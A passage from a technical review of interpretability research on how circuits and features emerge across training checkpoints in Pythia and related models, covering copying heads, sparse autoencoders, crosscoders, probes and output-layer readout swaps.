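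However, the evidence for harmful copying is weakest in this run. The 95 percent interval for its gain of 0.18 starts at 0.004. The selected heads raised LD by 0.319, only slightly more than the 0.316 for the best of 200 control groups. The dense checkpoints date the effect more precisely, but it is clearer in the released models.

### Why copying might come first

In ordinary text, a name that has just come up twice is probably a reasonable guess for the next name. Sentences where that guess fails may be too rare to matter much early in training. Dahiya and Blondin tested a simple version of this idea by training small transformers on sequences of three symbols. Between 90 and 98 percent of the examples followed a copying rule, and the rest followed an exception:

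x, y, z → z

a, b, a → b

In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance after training began. In nine of them, changing the repeated symbol first helped and later hurt, as in Pythia. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce the pattern. Pythia's dip may still have a different cause, since these models may not contain anything like its copying heads.

The researchers also trained two small models on ordinary web text. Both leaned towards the repeated name for long stretches, but they weren't trained long enough to develop the strong preference for the right name that Pythia eventually did. Finding out why models learn copying first from natural text would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training, much as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's syntax heads.

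### How far the account extends

The full account, with copying heads and a later suppressor, covers one task in three small models, but the dip in accuracy is more widespread. At step 2,000, accuracy was 32.3 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 42.0 percent in Pythia-12B, and replacing the activation at the second mention helped at that step but hurt at the end of training. In two GPT-2 runs, the heads that would later suppress the name had almost no effect at step 1,500, when both models preferred the wrong name. In OLMo-1B, replacing the activation at the second mention also helped early and hurt later, although the early improvement was only 0.045.

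Results on other tasks were mixed. In one test, the models had to give a plausible end year after "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17". Replacing the activation for the starting year's last two digits helped at step 1,000 and hurt at the end of training in all three main models, but the 410M model never scored below chance at step 1,000. In a test of fact recall with a competing answer nearby, accuracy fell from 57 percent at step 512 to 8 percent at step 3,000, then recovered to 92 percent. There was no reversal in a test of choosing a verb to match its subject.

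The way Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads also limits what the results show. They picked the copying heads because replacing them helped, and the suppressor because replacing it hurt. Testing the copying heads on new prompts guards against chance findings, but the group may be incomplete, and some of its heads may do different jobs. The suppressor's effect in the finished model is large partly because they picked the head with the largest effect. The transplant is better evidence because they didn't use it to choose the head.

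The copying heads also do not stay harmful. Replacing the same heads later in training brought much smaller and less consistent gains, and in the released 160M model the group eventually became useful. The harm is therefore temporary, but the heads and their ability to copy may persist. Copying names helps the model reach the right answer once other heads can rule out John.

### Does this contradict the finding of stable circuits?

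The two studies mostly describe different periods. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 950 to 3,800), and they tested the algorithm only after the whole circuit had formed. The dip falls within or just before that range. Their finding can hold for the rest of training even though the model did something else at step 2,000.

The dip does give researchers a reason to study circuits at poorly performing checkpoints, though a reader might conclude otherwise from their paper. A model that is right 32 percent of the time on a two-way choice isn't guessing, and interventions can explain its errors. The dip also limits the paper's suggestion that analyzing the finished model gives insight into earlier phases of training. This holds only back to the point where the circuit formed, which a researcher has to establish. Tracing the finished suppressor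 backwards would show that it was inactive at step 2,000, but would not reveal the heads that were pushing the model towards John.

A model's parts can also change greatly while its algorithm stays the same, as in the turnover Xu found among induction heads. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, report similar turnover in subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They studied Pythia 1B and ten seeds of the 410M model, all of which learned the task by about step 2,000.

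In the 1B model, two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early on, and a third replaced them later. The neurons that processed the subject changed less. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of these neurons that accounted for at least half of the model's preference. At step 18,000 the set had 21 neurons, 18 of which were still in it at the end of training. An explanation based on the finished model would include many of the right neurons for step 18,000, but could include the wrong head for an early checkpoint, even though the model already chose the correct verb almost every time.

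## Following individual features across checkpoints

The studies of induction, grammar and name copying each began with a behaviour that researchers already knew how to test. A broader approach is to list a model's features at every checkpoint, without deciding in advance which ones matter, and follow each one through training. Researchers need a way to find features and a way to recognize the same feature at two checkpoints, and the second has proved harder.

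### More features than dimensions

Each activation in Pythia-160M is a list of 768 numbers, but the model seems to use far more than 768 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others.

Overlapping features interfere, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading the activation along the second direction gives cos 120° = −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the true strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off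 in trained toy models, which suppress small interference but also shrink the true values.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It turns an activation a into a code f, which has one entry per feature and consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

f = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D f + c

The autoencoder learns the encoder E, the decoder D and the constant offsets b and c. Each column dᵢ of D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes

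‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes activating many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The method needs only activations, not labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found the resulting features easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

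One way to follow features across checkpoints is to train a sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint and compare the dictionaries. The order of the features in each dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 3,061 in another. The Hungarian algorithm can solve this ordering problem by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Dictionaries trained on the same model can also differ in content. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. Even with the best pairing, only 42 percent of the features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. A researcher who saw this much difference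 between dictionaries from two checkpoints might conclude that most of the model's features had changed, even though a different seed alone can produce it.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features recurring across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features matter little individually, but groups of them can span a subspace that every dictionary recovers but splits into different features.

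Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired features whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training, and more than half of these existed by step 1,000. Removing all the lasting features raised the loss of the 410M model by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for a similar number of broad features that did not last. In the 160M model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping error ranges.

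Stecher and colleagues also report that about 40 times as many features appeared per step in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards. Unstable dictionaries could account for much of that difference. After step 1,000, their checkpoints are 28,400 steps apart on average. If mismatches made the same number of features look new in every interval, the rate per step would fall 28-fold even in a model that had stopped changing.

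### Carrying one dictionary forward

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, avoided the pairing step by training the autoencoders in sequence. Their method, SAE-Track, starts from random weights only for the first checkpoint. For each later checkpoint, it continues training the previous autoencoder, which takes as little as a twentieth of the steps. Because activations change gradually, a feature tends to keep its index.

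In Pythia-410M, features that respond to a single token, such as "century", existed from the start. Features for broader concepts formed later. One of these, for user authentication, responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". Some features kept their meaning throughout, some changed meaning, and others went from noise to a recognizable pattern.

To measure this development, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that most strongly activated each feature at the end of training. At every checkpoint t, they computed

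M(t) = average similarity of the activations for these 25 tokens − average similarity of activations for random tokens

Token features scored high from step 0. Concept features mostly rose smoothly in score, and their directions often kept drifting after their meanings had settled. Stecher and colleagues report the same order using separate dictionaries.

M(t) can only follow features that exist at the end of training, because its examples come from that point. It would miss a mechanism as short-lived as the harmful name copying in Pythia. A stable index doesn't guarantee a stable feature. When a feature shifts from one token to another, the model may have reused a direction, or the autoencoder may have reused an idle entry. SAE-Track also sets the length of every direction to 1, so the length can't show how strongly a feature is present.

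### One code for all checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to checkpoints. They ran the same text through every checkpoint and trained a single crosscoder on all the activations:

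f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

Here x is a token in its context, aₜ(x) is its activation at checkpoint t, and σ sets weak entries to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get one shared code, from which each decoder rebuilds its own checkpoint's activation. A feature therefore has one activation fᵢ(x) for the whole run but a separate direction dₜ,ᵢ at each checkpoint. In its basic form, the loss is

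Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dₜ,ᵢ‖

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it responds to the same text, even if its direction changes. The length ‖dₜ,ᵢ‖, or decoder norm, measures how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint t.

For a toy example, take a single feature for plural nouns, three checkpoints and two-dimensional activations. The shared code is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for anything else. Ignoring the penalty for now, the crosscoder learns these directions:

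| Checkpoint | Activation for a plural noun | Direction learned | Decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Third | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

The norms show that the feature formed between the first and second checkpoints and then doubled in strength. Its direction also turned by 90 degrees.

The penalty for one plural noun is λ × (0 + 1 + 2) = 3λ. Weighting the penalty by the norms prevents the crosscoder from halving the code and doubling the directions to get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

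The penalty can still distort the history in two ways. First, suppose the crosscoder uses one feature for the second checkpoint and another for the third. The penalty is again λ × (1 + 2) = 3λ, so it gives no reason to prefer a single shared feature. Second, the penalty shrinks weak features. If a feature's true strength at some checkpoint is s, the best norm n minimizes

(s − n)² + λn

which gives n = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, true strengths of 0.2, 1 and 2 become norms of 0, 0.75 and 1.75. The feature existed at the first checkpoint, but the crosscoder would date it later.

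Minder, Dumas and colleagues found both problems when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). A crosscoder with this penalty labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most were not. The problems largely disappeared when they used a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and doesn't penalize norms.

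Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations but treats weak ones much as the basic version does. They checked the norms by training linear probes to predict, from each checkpoint's activations, whether a feature was active. Probe error tended to be smaller when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm is therefore a good general guide to a feature's strength, though it could still miss the first faint signs of a feature.

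### What 32 Pythia checkpoints showed

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of the 160M and 6.9B models, using 800 million tokens. The largest dictionary for the 160M model had 98,304 features, or 128 per activation dimension. The dictionary for the 6.9B model had 32,768 features.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random initial weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps. Some of these rose abruptly and others gradually, so the model did not acquire all its features at a single moment.

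Step 1,000 is only an approximate date for the change, because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. The retrained Pythia-160M run has 29 checkpoints between those two steps, so a crosscoder trained on them could date the change much more closely, at least for that run.

Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 could last for at most 66 percent, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

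Each of these later features had a direction after step 1,000 that was nearly at right angles to its direction before. Ge and colleagues describe this as a drastic change of direction, but unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles too. Because these features barely existed before step 1,000, their earlier directions may be mostly noise. The features then rotated more slowly, which is better evidence of real change, though their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000.

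More complex features tended to reach their peak strength later in training. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that connects varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of the peak, so complexity accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in peak time. This correlation doesn't show whether more complex features also first formed later.

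Ge and colleagues found the same two patterns in two other Pythia-160M seeds and when they trained the crosscoder on different text. A GPT-2 run also had features that began to form around step 1,000. Using every second checkpoint gave the same overall results in less detail, but removing checkpoints evenly is a milder test than removing the early ones.

### Word statistics first, features later

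The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is learning simple statistics during this time: how common each token is, and which token tends to follow which. They compared the model's predictions P with the frequencies Q in real text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

which is zero when the two match. The divergence fell quickly to a low value for both single tokens and pairs. Meanwhile, the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that knows only these frequencies. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase.

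They also measured how much of the activation space the features occupied. For each feature they computed

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other scores 1. The three features 120 degrees apart each score 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions they share. In Pythia-160M, the total first fell and then rose around the transition, eventually reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

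The order of the two phases is well supported, and it fits van der Wal and colleagues' finding that probes for linguistic information improve from about step 1,000. But some features already exist in the first phase. Predicting the next token from the current one requires only the identity of the current token, which the randomly initialized network already represents. The model can therefore learn word pairs without forming new features in its middle layers, by changing how later weights turn existing features into predictions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the last of those weights, the output layer, with a separate crosscoder.

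### Why induction features appear so late

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The timing is puzzling, though, because induction heads begin to form around step 400.

Part of the gap may come from the strict definition of an induction feature. In a text of the form A B … A B, the feature had to be active on the second A but not on the first, and this had to happen at least 20 times in its 20 strongest examples. An early induction head copies B, so its output may mainly strengthen a feature that represents B. That feature could also be active when the model predicts B for other reasons, and it would fail the test.

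The crosscoder can also divide one long-lived feature into several. In the 160M model, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages of repeated text and help with induction, each present only during its own part of training. At every checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one of these features was active. The model therefore had a feature for repetition long before step 10,000, and the late ones were replacements, perhaps with slightly different activation patterns. If the same happened in the 6.9B model, many of its late induction features could also be replacements.

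The crosscoder for the 6.9B model also covers only layer 16, so it can't detect what induction heads in later layers write. In Pythia 1B, new induction heads were still forming after step 10,000. Measuring prefix-matching scores and feature norms at the same checkpoints of the 6.9B model would show how much each explanation contributes. Until then, the late dates are best read as showing when specialized features appeared, long after the model could continue a repeated sequence.

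### Do these features affect the model's answers?

A large decoder norm means that a feature helps to rebuild the activation, but the model might not use it. Ge and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's effect on the model's preference m for the correct verb with

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

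where x̃ is the same sentence with the subject's number changed. The first factor is how much the feature differs between the two sentences, and the second is how strongly m responds to the feature. In practice, they averaged the second factor over ten points between the two sentences, because a single gradient can be misleading.

They then ablated the features with the largest estimated effects. Removing a few tens of features disrupted agreement, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. Random features had far less effect. Features for plural nouns formed first, then features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Three features had the largest effect at different points in training, much as attention heads replaced one another in other Pythia circuits. In the name task with Mary and John, removing the top features also hurt performance, but keeping only those features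 did not restore it.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) built their method around how features affect a task. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed a lot, and trained crosscoders on two or three at a time. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM with about a billion parameters each. For Pythia they used checkpoints labelled 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. At about 2 million tokens per step, these are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

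For each feature i and checkpoint c, they estimated the indirect effect IEᵢ(c), which is how far removing the feature shifts the model towards the wrong verb. The relative indirect effect is the checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIEᵢ(c) = |IEᵢ(c)| / Σ |IEᵢ(c′)|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. The table gives some of the results for Pythia.

| The feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
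|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| "man", including in "manned" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, the most important features mostly detected particular tokens or word endings. Later ones detected grammatical categories. New features kept gaining importance after accuracy on agreement had levelled off, so someone looking only at the benchmark score would have thought that learning was over. OLMo went through a similar change over a longer period.

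In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, while later ones were more often shared across languages. The overlap between languages was highest at the last checkpoint, especially for languages written in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and much of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets. The trend had exceptions, such as a feature for relative pronouns in five languages that was about equally important at all three checkpoints.

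Bayazit and colleagues checked their measure, the relative indirect effect, by ablating features one at a time. In Pythia, it had a correlation of 0.945 with the actual change in relative importance, compared with 0.787 for relative decoder norms. The comparison somewhat favours their measure, because they tested only features that already had large estimated effects. Still, it suggests that norms are a weaker guide to when the model uses a feature, and the norms were weakest for the earliest pair of checkpoints.

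The formula also discards the sign of each effect. If a feature hurts performance by 0.3 at one checkpoint and helps by 0.3 at another, each checkpoint gets 50 percent, as if the feature had the same effect at both. The activation at the second "John" in Pythia reversed its effect in this way. Researchers looking for temporary or harmful mechanisms therefore need the original effects as well as the shares.

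### Many checkpoints or a few

With 32 checkpoints, Ge and colleagues could follow a feature's rise, peak and decline. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder used only three, too few to follow a feature this closely. If a feature matters mostly at step 2,000, their crosscoder shows only that it became important after step 512 and lost importance some time before the end of training, which could mean step 3,000 or step 140,000.

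The smaller design is much cheaper, however. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, so its size grows in proportion to their number. For 98,304 features, 768 dimensions and 32 checkpoints, that comes to

2 × 98,304 × 768 × 32 ≈ 4.8 billion weights

or about 30 times as many as Pythia-160M itself. Storing the activations for 800 million tokens at 2 bytes per number would take another 39 TB, while the 32 sets of model weights take only about 10 GB. Training separate autoencoders of the same size takes about as much computation. But in their experiments across layers, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder needed up to about twice as much to reach the same loss.

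A practical compromise would be to find interesting periods with a measure that takes little compute, such as accuracy or attention scores, and then train a crosscoder on closely spaced checkpoints from those periods. The training set should also include the final checkpoint, to show which features survive.

Both studies analyzed one layer at a time. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on every layer of the 160M model and found similar patterns in most middle layers, while most features in the first two layers existed from initialization. Each layer had its own crosscoder, so features were numbered separately in each layer, and a feature that first forms in layer 9 can't appear in the crosscoder for layer 6.

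Splitting also makes features harder to follow across checkpoints, and larger dictionaries make it worse. When Ge and colleagues increased the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the number of separate features for repeated text also grew, although nearly every checkpoint still used only one. Frequently active features were the most likely to split. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active often and hard to interpret. A frequently active feature that seems to vanish may therefore have continued under another index, which researchers can check by searching for similar directions at neighbouring checkpoints.

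The opposite error would be to combine unrelated features under one index. Ge and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the shared code would activate both at once and make the reconstruction worse. However, the three-checkpoint crosscoder that Bayazit and colleagues trained misses a good deal of what the final Pythia model uses. When they replaced the final checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.54. For comparison, the loss of Pythia-160M fell by 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

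### Reconstruction and use

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how far reconstructing a model's activations can diverge from preserving its predictions. They took eight checkpoints from each of seven language models, broke the activations into components using four standard mathematical methods, and looked for a small set of components that would preserve either the activation or the model's predictions. They did not follow individual concepts or determine when they formed.

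| Components chosen to preserve | Share of components kept | Reconstruction error | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. The small set rebuilt the activations almost that badly, yet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These shares depend on the strength of the penalty for keeping components, and Bernas and colleagues used only one penalty strength. They also tested only one predicted token per text, so the same components might not be enough to generate a longer passage.

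Still, the gap is a problem for dating features by decoder norm. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so it may give a large norm to a feature that the model hardly uses and a small one to a feature that its predictions depend on. Training the crosscoder to preserve predictions instead would address this directly, but each training step would then require running the remaining layers of every checkpoint.

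## How the output layer affects the dating of what a model has learned

A simpler way to date a change than using crosscoders is to give every checkpoint the same test and note when the answers become correct. Researchers can do this for any task with a known answer, and can use it to compare models from different developers.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether different models learn skills in the same order. They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360 families, the last of which includes Amber and Crystal. For each model, they took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training. Pythia trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its checkpoints came from the whole run.

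The test had 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. In one simple task, the model had to turn "run" into "running". In a composite version, it had to answer "RUNNING". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80 percent in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues then ranked the tasks by date for each model and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

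ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's ranks in the two models. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The average over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple text changes such as uppercasing, word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally the harder composite tasks.

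In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. Those three all involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task could use a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words, so the composites may have been easier.

Agreement between models depends on what counts as learned. For nine of the models, fixed thresholds gave average correlations of 0.79 to 0.86. When the researchers instead counted a task as learned when a model reached 50 or 80 percent of its own best accuracy, the average fell to about 0.5. For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, it was only 0.08.

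Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models. Under the 50 percent rule, a model that never gets beyond 10 percent accuracy counts as having learned the task at 5 percent, when it can't really do it. That objection is fair, but fixed thresholds also introduce a bias. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last in its ranking, so the rankings of two models that fail at the same hard tasks match on those tasks even though neither model learned them. Part of the 0.81 probably reflects which tasks are hard rather than when models learn them.

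The researchers also compared how the models represented the tasks internally. For most models, they computed one vector per task by averaging the activations at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. Using only this similarity, the researchers could predict how accuracy on an unseen composite task had developed. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model.

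### A correct answer depends on two things

All tests of a model's answers go through its last layer, the readout. The readout is a matrix with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. After the other layers have produced the final hidden state h, the model scores each token by multiplying h by that token's row w:

logit = h · w

Training changes both h and w. In *Learning to Read Out*, Matteo He and colleagues point out that a newly correct answer can therefore come from a better hidden state, a better readout, or the two changing together. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

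Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term is the effect of the new state with the old readout, the second is the effect of the new readout with the old state, and the third is nonzero only if both have changed.

For a choice between "are" and "is", only the difference between the two rows matters, d = w(are) − w(is). The model prefers "are" if h · d is positive. Suppose that at an early checkpoint

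h = (1, 2), d = (1, −1), so h · d = −1

and at a later one

h = (1, 3), d = (1, 1), so h · d = 4

The model has switched from "is" to "are", and the score has risen by 5. The change in the state contributes (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1, the change in the readout contributes (1, 2) · (0, 2) = 4, and the two changes together contribute a further (0, 1) · (0, 2) = 2. With the old readout, the new state would have made the answer worse. A researcher who saw only the outputs could measure the rise of 5 but could not divide it into these three contributions.

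Scores that give partial credit, the usual remedy when a test makes progress look sudden, don't solve this problem because they are calculated from the same logits. Measures of attention, such as the prefix-matching score for induction heads, avoid it.

### One hidden state with two readouts

After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". When the researchers kept the hidden state but replaced the readout with the one from the end of training, "are" became more probable than "is". On 320 prompts of this kind, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0 to 92.5 percent.

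The model seems to have learned the answer before its readout could produce it. However, the coordinates a model uses internally can drift during training, so the two readouts may differ partly by a rotation. When the team rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible and repeated the test, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent, below the 80.0 percent the model achieved with its own readout.

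A rotation preserves the length of every row and the angles between rows. The gain therefore depends on how the final readout's rows line up with the early hidden states, and not only on how the readout arranges words relative to one another. The test is imperfect because the team fitted the rotation to the whole vocabulary, which may have turned the rows for "is" and "are" away from the direction that matters for this task.

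Swapping readouts gave more robust results on ordinary text. When the team scored Pythia-1B's early hidden states on Wikipedia articles in nine languages, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 for states from step 256 and by 0.15 for states from step 512. On a smaller sample, a somewhat later readout still worked best for these states after rotation and several other adjustments.

But English made up only 2.3 percent of the tokens in this test, while Pythia's training data is about 97 percent English. On the English text, the readout was only slightly behind the states. The best swap lowered the loss by 0.05 for states from step 256 and 0.06 for states from step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the loss for step-256 states by 0.73.

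### What probes found before the outputs changed

A linear probe reads the hidden state without using the readout. The researchers trained probes to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and compared their accuracy with the model's accuracy in choosing between two verb forms. They did the same for "himself" and "herself", where the probe had to identify the gender. In the table, "best other readout" means the most accurate readout from any other checkpoint except the final one.

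| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
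| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

For the verb tasks, a probe on the hidden states clearly separated singular from plural subjects by step 512, while the model's choices were still no better than guessing. For "himself" and "herself", the probe and the outputs improved together.

If only the readout had been behind, a later readout should have produced the right verb from the same hidden states, but the column for other readouts shows that none of the intermediate ones did. At step 512, the states separated the two kinds of subject, but apparently along a direction that none of these readouts used to distinguish the verbs. The states probably also had to change before the model could answer correctly. The results support the claim that a model starts to encode number earlier than its outputs suggest, but they don't show that the readout alone caused the delay.

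The length of the delay is also uncertain. On the first two tasks, the model's choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the comparison, so the probe may have been ahead by a few dozen steps or by several hundred. A run with a checkpoint every 50 steps, such as the retrained Pythia-160M, could settle this.

These dates are earlier than in PolyPythias, where probes for linguistic information improved only from about step 1,000. An easier task may explain the difference, since the simplest prompts here combined 20 nouns with eight fixed phrases, which made probing easier than identifying parts of speech or named entities in natural text.

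A probe's accuracy on a trained model should be compared with its accuracy at step 0, because a probe can score well before any training. On the 6.9B model at step 0, a probe scored 93 percent in a version of the name task with Mary and John, and 86 percent in a task asking which of two numbers was greater. A random network's activations still carry information about which tokens it received, and a probe can learn that 95 is usually the greater number and 4 usually isn't. At the end of training, the probe scored 100 percent on the number task and the model's outputs scored 63 percent, but this gap doesn't show that the model had computed which number was greater and failed to output it.

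All these tests offer only two answers, so they overstate how well the model's output reflects what it has learned. For sentences like the one about the author and the senators, the finished 6.9B model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one 75 percent of the time, but the correct form was never its most likely next token.

### A crosscoder for the readout

The team trained a crosscoder on the readout's weights, instead of on activations, to track how the readout changed during training. For each token, the crosscoder takes the token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints and reconstructs all 32 rows from a small set of shared features. The vocabulary stays the same throughout training, so the row for "cat" at one checkpoint corresponds to the row for "cat" at every other.

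This method needs no text and covers every token in the vocabulary, including ones that would rarely appear in a text sample. The readouts from 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M take up about 2.5 GB in 16-bit numbers, while storing activations for an ordinary crosscoder on the same model could take 39 TB.

As in the crosscoders on activations, a feature has one strength z for each token and a direction D(t) for each checkpoint t. It is active for that token at checkpoint t if

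z · ‖D(t)‖ > θ

where θ is a threshold that the crosscoder learns. For a given hidden state, a longer direction means that the feature moves the logits of its tokens further. The crosscoders for three Pythia models and OLMo-2 7B accounted for 81 to 92 percent of the variation in the rows.

The team then looked for a period when several kinds of change happened together, such as features growing, fading and changing direction. In all three Pythia models, this was between step 512 and about step 1,600. Twenty of the 21 crosscoders they trained with different settings or seeds gave the same result. The end of the period is only approximate, because the team used windows of a fixed width on a logarithmic scale, so any window that starts at step 512 ends at about step 1,600. Only two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the period.

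Another test, which didn't use the crosscoder, supports the early date. The team trained probes on the readout's rows to recognize 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the probes couldn't recognize any of the categories at the start of training, but they could recognize all 35 by step 1,000. For 33 of the categories, the largest improvement came between steps 128 and 1,000.

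The result for OLMo-2 was weaker. Its readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or roughly 38 to 118 billion tokens. But when the team randomly shifted the individual measures in time, about 12 percent of the shifts gave a result at least as strong, compared with between 0.5 and 4 percent for Pythia.

Pythia's readout had finished its main reorganization after about 3.4 billion tokens. If the checkpoints in the study by Liu and colleagues are spread evenly over the run, they are about 15 billion tokens apart, so nearly all of them come after the reorganization. In that case, the reorganization can't explain much of the order in which Pythia models learned the tasks. For OLMo-2, the reorganization overlaps with the period the study examines.

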